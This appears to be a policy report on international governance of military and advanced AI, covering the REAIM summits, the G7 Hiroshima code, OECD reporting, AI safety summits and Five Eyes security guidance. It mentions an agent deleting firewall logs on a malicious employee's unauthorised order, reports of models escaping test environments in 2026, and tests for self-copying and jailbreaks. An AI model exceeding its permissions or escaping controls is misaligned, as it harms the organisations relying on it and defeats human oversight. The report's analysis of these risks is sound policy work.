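Suppose a defence ministry wants software that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video and suggests them as targets. Under the national measures, the soldiers who would use the software would help develop and test it. The ministry would assess the legal, humanitarian and operational risks before using it, and update the assessment as conditions changed. Testers would approve the software only for the uses they had tested. If they had tested it on tanks in open country, a commander could not assume that it would work in a city full of lorries and buses.

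Lawyers would then review the software if it counted as a weapon or a means of warfare, which many states already have a duty to do under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Operators would train on the system before using it in the field. Once it was in use, the ministry would keep records that let investigators reconstruct mistakes and have a procedure for reporting incidents. A named official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", would coordinate all this across the government.

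Most of these steps are specific enough to check. A parliament could ask whether the official has been appointed, whether operators finished their training and whether the logs from the last exercise were kept. But endorsing states do not have to report to anyone, and no REAIM body examines what they have done. The text is vaguer about how much a human must decide, which is the hardest question. Software should support human judgement and not replace it, but the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate", as in NATO's principles.

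Internationally, the text encourages states to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. They could exchange their policies and methods of legal review, hold joint exercises, visit one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of this is voluntary, and the information exchanges and visits are subject to national security, so a state could withhold anything useful from foreign visitors and still be following the text.

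One passage, new for a document of this kind, warns that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them. It also mentions artificial general intelligence (systems that would match people across most mental tasks) and superintelligence (systems that would far exceed them). It does not say what a defence ministry should do if any of this happens.

At the summit, UNIDIR and the UN's human rights office also launched a voluntary framework for companies that supply military AI, with Microsoft and Hitachi America among the collaborators. Governments in all the 2025 consultations called companies decisive, so the framework may matter as much as the summit's main text, though neither is binding.

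### The Global Commission's five recommendations

The drafters could draw on expert advice from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched at the 2023 summit. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it, and its 17 other members included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. The commission published its conclusions in September 2025 as *Responsible by Design*. The title refers to the idea that engineers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start.

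Pathways to Action adopts that idea by name and "takes note" of the report. According to RSIS, the document took up two of the report's five core recommendations.

| Recommendation | In Pathways to Action? |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes |
| Agree, at a legally binding level, that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | No |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, backed by training and testing | Yes |
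| Set up a permanent dialogue among states, companies and civil society | No |
| Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge | No |

The two that remained are ones a government can carry out alone and at its own pace. The other three would need a new legal obligation or a new institution. RSIS suggests that states are wary of paying for more institutions, which seems likely.

RSIS judges the last two rows slightly too strictly. Pathways to Action calls on future hosts to continue the work, so it assumes there will be more summits, though it does not make them permanent. It also promotes regional centres of excellence, knowledge hubs and directories of contacts. These would provide some of what a central network would, but less evenly, because each region would have to fund its own.

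The omission of nuclear weapons is harder to explain. In October 2025 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, drew attention to the recommendation and encouraged states to use every available forum to address the danger, according to *Responsible by Design* (2025), an account by her office, UNODA. The REAIM text issued four months later did not mention nuclear weapons.

RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states, which do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals, noting that all of them voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. Yet the United States had endorsed the Seoul text, which called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed government can evidently accept the principle in a non-binding text, so the drafters could have repeated the Seoul sentence without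 adopting the commission's demand for binding law. If they left it out to attract more nuclear-armed states, they failed to win over the two that mattered most, although France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom did endorse.

The commission's recommendation was less firm than its heading. It called for agreement "at a legally binding level" but said that states could pursue the commitment through national policy declarations as well as an international agreement.

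### The American declaration and a French one

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit, then spent most of 2023 gathering support. According to Wang, 45 countries joined in November, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea but not China. By 22 November, 47 states had joined, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023).

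States that endorse the declaration set out in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* say they should use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, weigh its risks and benefits, and limit unintended bias and accidents. The declaration also lists practical measures, including legal reviews, senior officials' oversight of the most consequential uses, testing for well-defined purposes, training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this overlaps with NATO's principles and with what REAIM later asked for in A Coruña.

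The declaration went further than REAIM in its follow-up. The endorsing states held a plenary meeting in 2024 and formed three working groups, on assurance (checking that systems work as intended), accountability and oversight. In such groups, officials from different countries could have compared how they test systems or investigate accidents, and perhaps written common guidelines.

That work depended on one powerful sponsor, the United States, and stopped when the US administration changed at the start of 2025. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) describes a pause in all efforts to advance the declaration. Governments that endorsed it can still follow its measures at home, but the US government no longer convenes them.

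At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, France gathered endorsements for a narrower text, the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems. It covers weapons, whereas REAIM and the American declaration also cover uses such as logistics and intelligence. A government could endorse all three texts within three years, announcing its support for human responsibility each time, although its army might need to make only one set of changes.

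### Middle powers without the great powers

RSIS calls endorsement a barometer of how far states support limits on military AI, and considers the fall in endorsements a cause for concern. Signing a voluntary text commits a government to very little, so a refusal is more informative. A government that refuses is unlikely to accept a binding text with the same content, unless it stayed out because the voluntary one was too weak.

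The fall in endorsements is a less reliable measure of the series' success because the three texts asked for different things. In 2023, around 60 states agreed that military AI needed attention. Three years later, the hosts asked states to appoint officials, keep logs and limit each system to the uses it had passed tests for. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR had warned in Seoul that moving too fast would put many countries off (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*). It was therefore foreseeable that a more useful text would lose some support. It is impossible to tell from the numbers how much of the loss came from the text and how much from the quarrel between Washington and Europe, since both changed at once.

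Governments remained interested in military AI. Most UN members voted for further talks on the subject two months before the summit in A Coruña, which 85 states attended, compared with over 90 in Seoul.

Supporters of REAIM reply that middle powers, states with considerable influence but less than the United States or China, started the process and can continue it. The fate of the American declaration supports their argument. REAIM has passed from the Netherlands to South Korea to Spain, and it survived losing the United States and China because neither was running it.

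How much the middle powers can achieve depends on the measure. They can test, train and keep records without anyone else's cooperation. Their choices also affect real weapons, because the 45 include Ukraine, which is using AI-enabled drones in a war, and large arms exporters such as France, Germany, South Korea and Türkiye. If these exporters built logs and a stop function into the weapons they sell, even buyers unaware of REAIM would get them.

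But measures against escalation, such as crisis lines, matter most between states whose misunderstandings could lead to war. Those are more likely to be the United States and China, Russia and NATO, or India and Pakistan than Spain and the Netherlands. Of these likelier adversaries, only Pakistan and most of NATO have endorsed the text. The reply therefore fails for these measures, and the great powers' absence is as serious as the critics think.

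### Nairobi in 2027

Kenya announced on 19 June 2026 that it would host the fourth summit, the first in Africa. The Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026) gave the dates as 7–8 April 2027, but Kenya has since moved the meeting to 14–15 April, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026). The government wants the summit to focus on carrying out earlier promises, partly by building the skills and institutions that armed forces need.

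Kenya co-hosted the Seoul summit and held both African consultations, so it knows the process well. It may be better placed than a European host to bring in African governments, few of which endorsed the last text. Their priorities could shift the agenda towards, for example, practical help with testing drones before governments buy them.

Harjani wants Kenya to stop treating a new document as the main result. He proposes working groups to write guidelines on particular problems, as the American declaration's groups were meant to do. He also proposes a permanent forum for companies and more training through the regional consultations. He argues that REAIM suits technical questions that would not fit a General Assembly debate, such as how to test military AI.

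*The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, January 2025) had already argued that the Seoul text would achieve nothing unless countries committed resources to it. A working group is difficult because governments must send engineers and lawyers to meetings for several years, which costs far more than signing a text. Fewer than 45 states would probably do this, but a dozen could produce a common test for targeting software, which none of the three summits has done.

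## How the G7, the OECD and the AI summits use voluntary pledges

The REAIM summits ask governments to make promises about their own armed forces. The G7 has written a code of conduct for civilian AI and asked companies to follow it. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent staff. A different member chairs it each year, and its joint texts need everyone's agreement.

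G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. Five months later they welcomed a code of conduct and promised to keep it up to date (G7, 2023). The G7 moved much faster than the CCW's experts, partly because few governments had to agree and partly because nearly all the work under the code falls to companies.

### What the code asks companies to do

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions. Some are about privacy, labelling AI-generated content or using AI for health and the climate. Four are largely about security:

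- test models before and after release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, exploiting software flaws, or copying themselves
- watch for misuse and weaknesses after release, for example by paying outsiders who report flaws
- share information about security risks and attempts to get round safeguards with other companies and with governments
- protect model weights, algorithms and servers from theft, including by employees

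Under the G7 code, companies should match their precautions to the risk, which each company judges for itself. The code doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what result should stop a release. It is meant as a stopgap "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The EU has since developed such rules in its AI Act and Code of Practice, which cover many of the same dangers.

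### Sixty reports to the OECD

The G7 governments had also promised to find ways to monitor the code. They gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire, which its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes as a standard way for organisations to show how their practices match the 11 actions.

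The first version of the OECD's questionnaire for companies had 39 questions. Suppose one asked whether a company tests its models for biological risks. The company could describe its testers, the number of trials and how often the model gave dangerous help. Or it could write only that it takes the risk seriously and link to its policy. The OECD would publish either answer, since it does not review or verify what companies send.

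By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, from about 44 organisations. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. The list does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developers. Chinese developers are ineligible because the framework is open only to organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or its AI partnership or have adopted its AI principles, and China meets none of these conditions.

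The number of reports is a poor guide to how many of the most dangerous models are covered, because only a handful of the 44 organisations build frontier models. The others include a Korean school and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of a second version of the questionnaire. A determined host can evidently recruit companies at home, but the frontier developers that have not reported are based in other countries.

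More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version at its launch in May 2026, and the OECD (2026) asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next review. By mid-November, only about 20 of those organisations were listed with a report from that year. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those without one. They may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

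### What researchers found in the reports

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisations Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines the first 24 reports. The researchers also surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described a whole company's practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Companies often described programmes for attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but they rarely gave error rates or test scores. A customer comparing two developers could therefore learn that both had a safety team, but not whose model was harder to misuse. Most companies also failed to separate their current practices from their plans.

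The reports lacked detail partly because many of the questions asked only whether a company did something. Some of the vagueness was probably deliberate. Bogen and colleagues found that large developers under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they could have, and pointed readers to documents they had already published. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the framework submitted a report.

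The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the first 20 reports, says that several participants found that reporting clarified roles and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. They also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty. A company that admits a weakness could indeed rank below one that hides it. But without comparison, good practices give a company little advantage over one that merely writes a good report.

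The second version separates questions for companies that develop models from those for companies that only use them, which should make reports easier to compare. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking companies to name the risks they face and match each one to a remedy, but the second version still does not do this. The paper's evidence suggests that companies left to choose which risks to name will name the familiar ones. The researchers searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers whose shares are not publicly traded, so the figures may not hold for them.

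### The Friends Group and the G20

In May 2024 Japan opened the Hiroshima AI Process to other governments through a Friends Group. By March 2026 the group had 66 member countries and regions and 38 partner organisations, such as companies and UN agencies (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Members include Argentina, Cambodia, India and Israel.

Members support "the spirit" of the process, but this does not commit them to making their companies report. Their 2026 plan consists of voluntary projects, mostly workshops, websites and training. One of the more useful may be Japan and Singapore's comparison of the G7's code with ASEAN's guide, because a company operating in both regions could see which steps satisfy both.

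The G20, which brings the G7 countries together with China, India, Russia and other large economies, has played a smaller part. In 2019 it adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Its latest leaders' declaration, from the November 2025 Johannesburg summit that the United States boycotted, treats AI mainly as a tool for development. The United States chairs the G20 in 2026 and is due to host the leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

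### Evian and the question of access

By June 2025 the G7 had shifted its focus towards growth, and the leaders' statement on AI from the G7 (2025) was about prosperity and adoption. The group returned to security in 2026, when the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) warned on 29 May that malicious actors could misuse AI for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers also praised the Hiroshima reports and planned talks on making companies' risk assessments easier to compare.

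On 12 June, three days before the G7 leaders met in Evian, the United States ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, including Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic shut down two models worldwide without notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). The models were unavailable until 1 July. The other six governments had therefore just learned, when they arrived in Evian, that the United States could cut off a tool their cyber defenders wanted.

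G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to such models, Stargardter reported for Reuters in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). They did not agree on a joint declaration about access, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

The G7 leaders agreed to modest steps. One paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) deals with frontier AI. In it, they ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks further, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The paragraph does not mention the Hiroshima code. Bitter reports that the leaders also agreed to work towards common standards for assessing AI models. If this led to shared tests, it would fix the main weakness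 of the OECD reports.

The heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders for lunch on the last day of the summit. According to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), it was only the second G7 summit to include a formal session with business leaders. OpenAI had already filed a report under a code that leaves most decisions to AI labs. Its head, Sam Altman, told the governments, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

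### From catastrophe to access

A separate series of AI summits has collected pledges from governments and companies. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park, where China and the United States both signed a declaration warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

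| Summit | Governments' text | Who endorsed it | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | 28 states and the EU, including China and the United States | Some agreed to let governments test new models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 states and the EU, but not China | To set limits on severe risks and publish them |
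| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | 62 states, the African Union and the EU, including China but not the United Kingdom or the United States | No successor to the Seoul pledges |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI's benefits and access to them | Nearly 90 states and international organisations, including China, the United Kingdom and the United States | To share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages |

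France, which organised the Paris summit with India, deliberately changed the subject. It renamed the series from "AI Safety" to "AI Action" and asked how more people could share in the technology. Safety was part of one of the declaration's six priorities, which included narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets and making AI environmentally sustainable.

Researchers who had long thought the earlier summits focused too much on speculative dangers welcomed the new agenda, according to Bruun and colleagues. It left room for existing problems, such as biased systems, the energy that large models consume, and models that work badly outside the English-speaking world. It also gave governments without a frontier AI company more to discuss.

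Those who wanted commitments on advanced AI were disappointed, and the Future of Life Institute urged states not to sign. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish their safety plans by the time of the Paris summit, but the organisers' programme gave them no clear opportunity to account for what they had done. This was the critics' best evidence, because the summit could have made time for it and still covered digital divides.

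The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. Observers linked the American refusal to the new administration's opposition to regulation. The British government cited national security and "global governance", and its refusal surprised many people because Britain had started the summit series. Both later endorsed the New Delhi text. The number of supporters roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, but the texts had shifted from catastrophic risk to wider access to AI. Almost any government can favour wider access, whereas a text about catastrophic risk implies that somebody may have to hold back a model.

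Switzerland plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, when the United States takes over the G7 presidency. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, calls for advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The dispute over Mythos shows how hard that is to achieve, because a model's ability to help a hospital's cyber defenders also makes it useful to someone attacking the hospital.

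### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads it, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

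The AI report is modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give negotiators an agreed set of facts. It likewise summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. Diplomats from a government with no testing laboratory of its own can cite the report when a company or a larger state dismisses a risk. Speakers on a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* called it the foundation for current debate. The UN's newer scientific panel has a similar task.

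Bengio's team reports to a series of summits whose host chooses the agenda, whereas climate scientists report to governments that meet every year under a treaty and have to negotiate. The French organisers did not invite him to present the first edition in the official programme, so he discussed it at side events. No government has to reply to the report's findings. A yearly edition also dates quickly, so his team has published shorter updates between editions.

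### Did companies keep the Seoul pledges?

Sixteen companies made the Seoul pledges in May 2024, and four more joined later. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to do four things:

- decide at what point a severe risk from one of its models would become intolerable
- explain how it would check whether a model was approaching that point
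- describe the safeguards it would then add
- not develop or deploy the model at all if the safeguards could not keep the risk below the limit

Each company also promised to publish a framework explaining all this before the Paris summit. This promise is the easiest to check. By late 2025, well after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published one.

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a European nonprofit that works on AI risk management, then assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria they based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%.

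These criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But two of the gaps concern the promise itself. The companies generally did not put a number on the risk they would tolerate, and they did not specify which model abilities would make them pause development. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether a company has passed its own limit.

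The study also measures what companies wrote, not what they did. The most important promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous, is the hardest to verify. If a company releases every model, only someone with access to its internal tests could tell whether the models all stayed below its limits or the company set the limits where no model would reach them.

### What voluntary codes can and cannot do

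The clearest advantage of a voluntary code is speed. The G7 asked companies to test for self-replicating models in October 2023, almost two years before the EU's duties for frontier models began to apply. Governments can also make more detailed technical requests than they could easily put in a treaty, and they can address companies directly in any country. The Chinese company Zhipu AI made the Seoul pledges even though China did not sign the ministers' statement there.

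Voluntary codes can also make later laws easier to write. Bruun and colleagues note that large developers were already considering biological, cyber and similar risks in their own testing, but not consistently. The EU's Code of Practice adopted the idea of a company safety framework, which would have been harder if no company had written one.

The case against voluntary codes is strongest where safety measures would hurt a company's business. The Hiroshima code has no penalty for skipping a test, and the only account of whether a company ran the test is the one it writes itself. The companies with the most to hide can decline to join. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons may also lose customers to a competitor that made no promise. Like NATO's rules, a code is therefore likely to work best where following it also benefits the company, as with protecting model weights, and worst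 where it calls for withholding a profitable model.

Governments could put pressure on developers to take part without passing a law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and other large customers treat a meaningful report as an advantage when choosing suppliers. A health ministry could, for example, require test results before buying a model. This would give developers that don't take part a commercial reason to report, but only if the ministry was willing to turn down a better or cheaper product from one that refused.

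Climate reporting offers some evidence of what happens when governments make voluntary disclosure mandatory. Companies first disclosed their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, then under a common framework, and later by law in some countries. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research cited by Saeri and colleagues. Emissions can be counted in tonnes, but AI has no comparable unit, so governments would have to decide which test results every developer must publish before a reporting duty could have a similar effect.

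## How cyber security agencies and AI safety institutes work together

Government technical agencies also cooperate on AI without waiting for a summit or treaty. Cyber security agencies publish joint advice on protecting AI systems. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, compare methods and run some tests together.

The cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States lead the joint advice. These countries have shared intelligence for decades in a partnership called the Five Eyes. Most of the agencies belong to the services that intercept foreign communications. One exception is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an American civilian agency that often signs the advice alongside the National Security Agency (NSA).

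An agency joins a text by co-sealing it, which means adding its official seal. An agency that objects to a passage can decline to co-seal the text, but it cannot stop the others from publishing it. The agencies can also build on a text one of them has already written. In March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) worked with agencies from seven other countries to revise and expand an Australian publication on AI supply chains into joint guidance.

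### Who signs the joint guidance

The broadest text is a set of guidelines from November 2023, a few weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the drafting with CISA. According to NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the guidelines cover the design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance of AI systems. Under their "secure by design" approach, developers should build in protection from the start. CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations from 18 countries behind the text.

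| Date | Subject | Five Eyes countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Developing AI securely | All five | Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea |
| April 2024 | Deploying AI systems | All five | None |
| May 2025 | Protecting AI data | All except Canada | None |
| March 2026 | AI supply chains | All five | Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
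| May 2026 | AI agents | All five | None |
| June 2026 | Frontier AI and cyber risk | All five | None |

In 2023 the British government wanted a global text to build on its summit, which probably explains the long list of signatories. The later texts are more specialised, and agencies that already work together every day can finish them without recruiting anyone else.

The May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It describes a company that lets an agent install security updates and gives it permission to change almost any file. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the employee has no authority to order this. The agencies' main remedy is to give each agent only the permissions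 its task requires. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

Seven weeks later, the heads of the same agencies urged organisations to bring AI tools into their security operations. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) warned that frontier models would transform cyber attack and defence within months. This advice is hard to combine with the earlier advice, because a tool that defends a network often needs access to sensitive systems. A hospital could let the tool search for flaws and have a person approve every repair, but it would lose some of the speed the agency heads wanted.

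In the June statement, the agency heads mainly addressed boards and executives and asked little of the companies that build frontier models. Their five practical steps were to expose fewer systems to the internet, install updates faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledged that these steps were not new but had become more urgent.

### Protecting a model's weights

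In NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the agencies explained how to protect model weights. The guidance is for organisations that run another company's model on their own servers or in a private cloud. Suppose a bank licenses a model with 100 billion weights to detect fraud. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up 200 gigabytes. A thief with access to it could copy it over a connection of one gigabit per second in about 27 minutes, then study the copy at length to find ways to get a fraudulent payment past the bank's model.

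To follow the guidance, the bank would need several kinds of protection:

- access: only a small group of employees can reach the weights, and two of them must act together
- encryption: the bank encrypts the file and keeps the key in a hardware security module, a separate device built to resist tampering
- isolation: the file sits in a closed-off part of the network, on machines with unneeded communication hardware switched off
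- limited answers: other programs get only the output they need from the model, because extra detail can help an attacker reconstruct what it has learned
- monitoring: the bank logs unusual activity and can immediately block a suspicious user

The bank should also hire outside experts to attack the system before it goes into use. These measures cost money and are inconvenient. Under the two-person rule, for example, two authorised employees have to be on call for the bank to be able to repair the model at night.

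The guidance sets no maximum number of people with access and no deadline for responding to an alarm. If staff read an alarm the next morning, they would be too late to stop a 27-minute theft, yet the bank could still report that it had an alarm. An auditor can confirm that the bank has taken each step but has no common standard for judging whether it has done enough. The developer's risk also depends on its other customers, because a thief needs only one badly protected copy.

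### A test in ten languages

AI safety institutes have a different problem. Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results. Governments agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November that year, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

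Among the members, the Commission's AI Office can enforce a law, while most of the institutes have no power over companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* notes that each government interprets its institute's purpose for itself.

In a first pilot, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They looked at its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a text they supplied.

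Singapore's institute then led a larger exercise in February 2025 to test whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Participants tested two models with downloadable weights in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both people and another AI model judged the answers.

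The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the differences varied with the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, which makes these differences harder to interpret. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 20% of prompts in both English and Swahili. If the judge missed one in 20 of those answers in English but one in five in Swahili, the measured rates would be 19% and 16%, and the model would wrongly appear safer in Swahili.

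Small differences may also be due to chance. If about 600 prompts per language were spread evenly over five subjects, each result would come from roughly 120 prompts. A measured failure rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The participants concluded that future tests needed translations suited to the local culture, more thoroughly tested instructions for the AI judge and clearer guidelines for the human graders. A literal translation can spoil a test without anyone noticing. For instance, a question about forging a cheque is a poor test of a model's safeguards in a country where hardly anyone has used cheques. The exercise was therefore more useful for improving the tests than for ranking the two models.

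A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cyber security. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores, which was sensible because agents' scores depend heavily on the set-up. If an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, a team that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, while a team that allows ten and counts any success will report about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

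### From safety to measurement

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership stayed the same. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, as Hersey and Yoo (2025) pointed out in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

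The British government said it made the change in response to the pace of AI development, and argued that better measurement would build the trust people need to adopt AI. The new purpose is narrower than the old one. An institute can measure how often a model breaks into a test network without deciding what rate would be too dangerous, whereas an institute working on safety eventually has to make that decision. The narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay, because its government opposes much AI regulation. Companies and regulators are left to decide what to do about a bad result.

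The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to best practice. The guide is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies or governments. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define what a test is for, choose suitable tasks, draw out a model's full abilities, record the settings and score the answers. Differences in these details explain the gap between the scores of 20% and 89%. Two institutes could check the guide by following it independently and seeing whether they get similar scores.

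Members also published advice on problems the guide does not settle. Singapore's institute considered how to test a complete product, including the software around the model. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about a test but withholding details such as questions on biological weapons. Such details could help an attacker, and if a developer trained a model on them, the model's later scores would be meaningless. The French institute advised teams with little money to start by identifying the decision a test should inform and the results that would change it. The network plans to focus on AI agents next.

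### How advice becomes a requirement

Neither the cyber agencies' guidance nor the network's guide is binding. NCSC NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of the March 2026 supply chain guidance, lets organisations decide which measures to take first and how to apply them.

A contract is the most direct way to turn this advice into an obligation. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the supply chain text is meant to inform buyers' questions and requirements for vendors. The 2024 deployment guidance tells organisations to get the developer's threat model, which describes how someone might attack the system. The bank could refuse to buy the fraud model without one, and could use the contract to require the developer to report any theft of the weights within a day. Ordinary contract law would then oblige the developer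 to make that report, even though the agencies' advice was voluntary.

Governments can do the same when they buy technology. New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC NZ, says in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* that it is working with other departments to build security into digital purchasing from the start. If those departments all ask for the same protections, a supplier has a commercial reason to build them into its standard product.

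Government guidance can also become a technical standard. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security that built on the 2023 guidelines. That April ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued a technical specification based on the code. Buyers in any country can cite the specification in a contract, which is simpler than negotiating each protection separately. The Five Eyes agencies, however, have described the standards relevant to AI agents as immature.

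Lawyers may also treat official advice as evidence of what a careful company should have done. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients to expect stricter compliance expectations after the guidance on agents and to keep records of how they reduced the risks. The firm has an interest in selling compliance advice, but its reasoning is plausible, because after a break-in an insurer or a court could reasonably ask why a company had ignored a warning from five governments.

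Little is known about how many organisations follow this guidance. The agencies publish the names of those who signed each text, but they do not collect reports from the organisations meant to use it. The OECD does collect such reports for the G7's code. The best indirect evidence is discouraging. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Google, Meta and other companies had test escapes in the summer of 2026 like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Security experts said the test environments had lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring.

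The 2024 guidance was for customers running finished models, so those companies did not necessarily ignore it. But it had already recommended isolating the environment and monitoring the network, and frontier developers have more money and expertise than almost any bank or hospital that might try to follow it.

### What the agencies cannot promise

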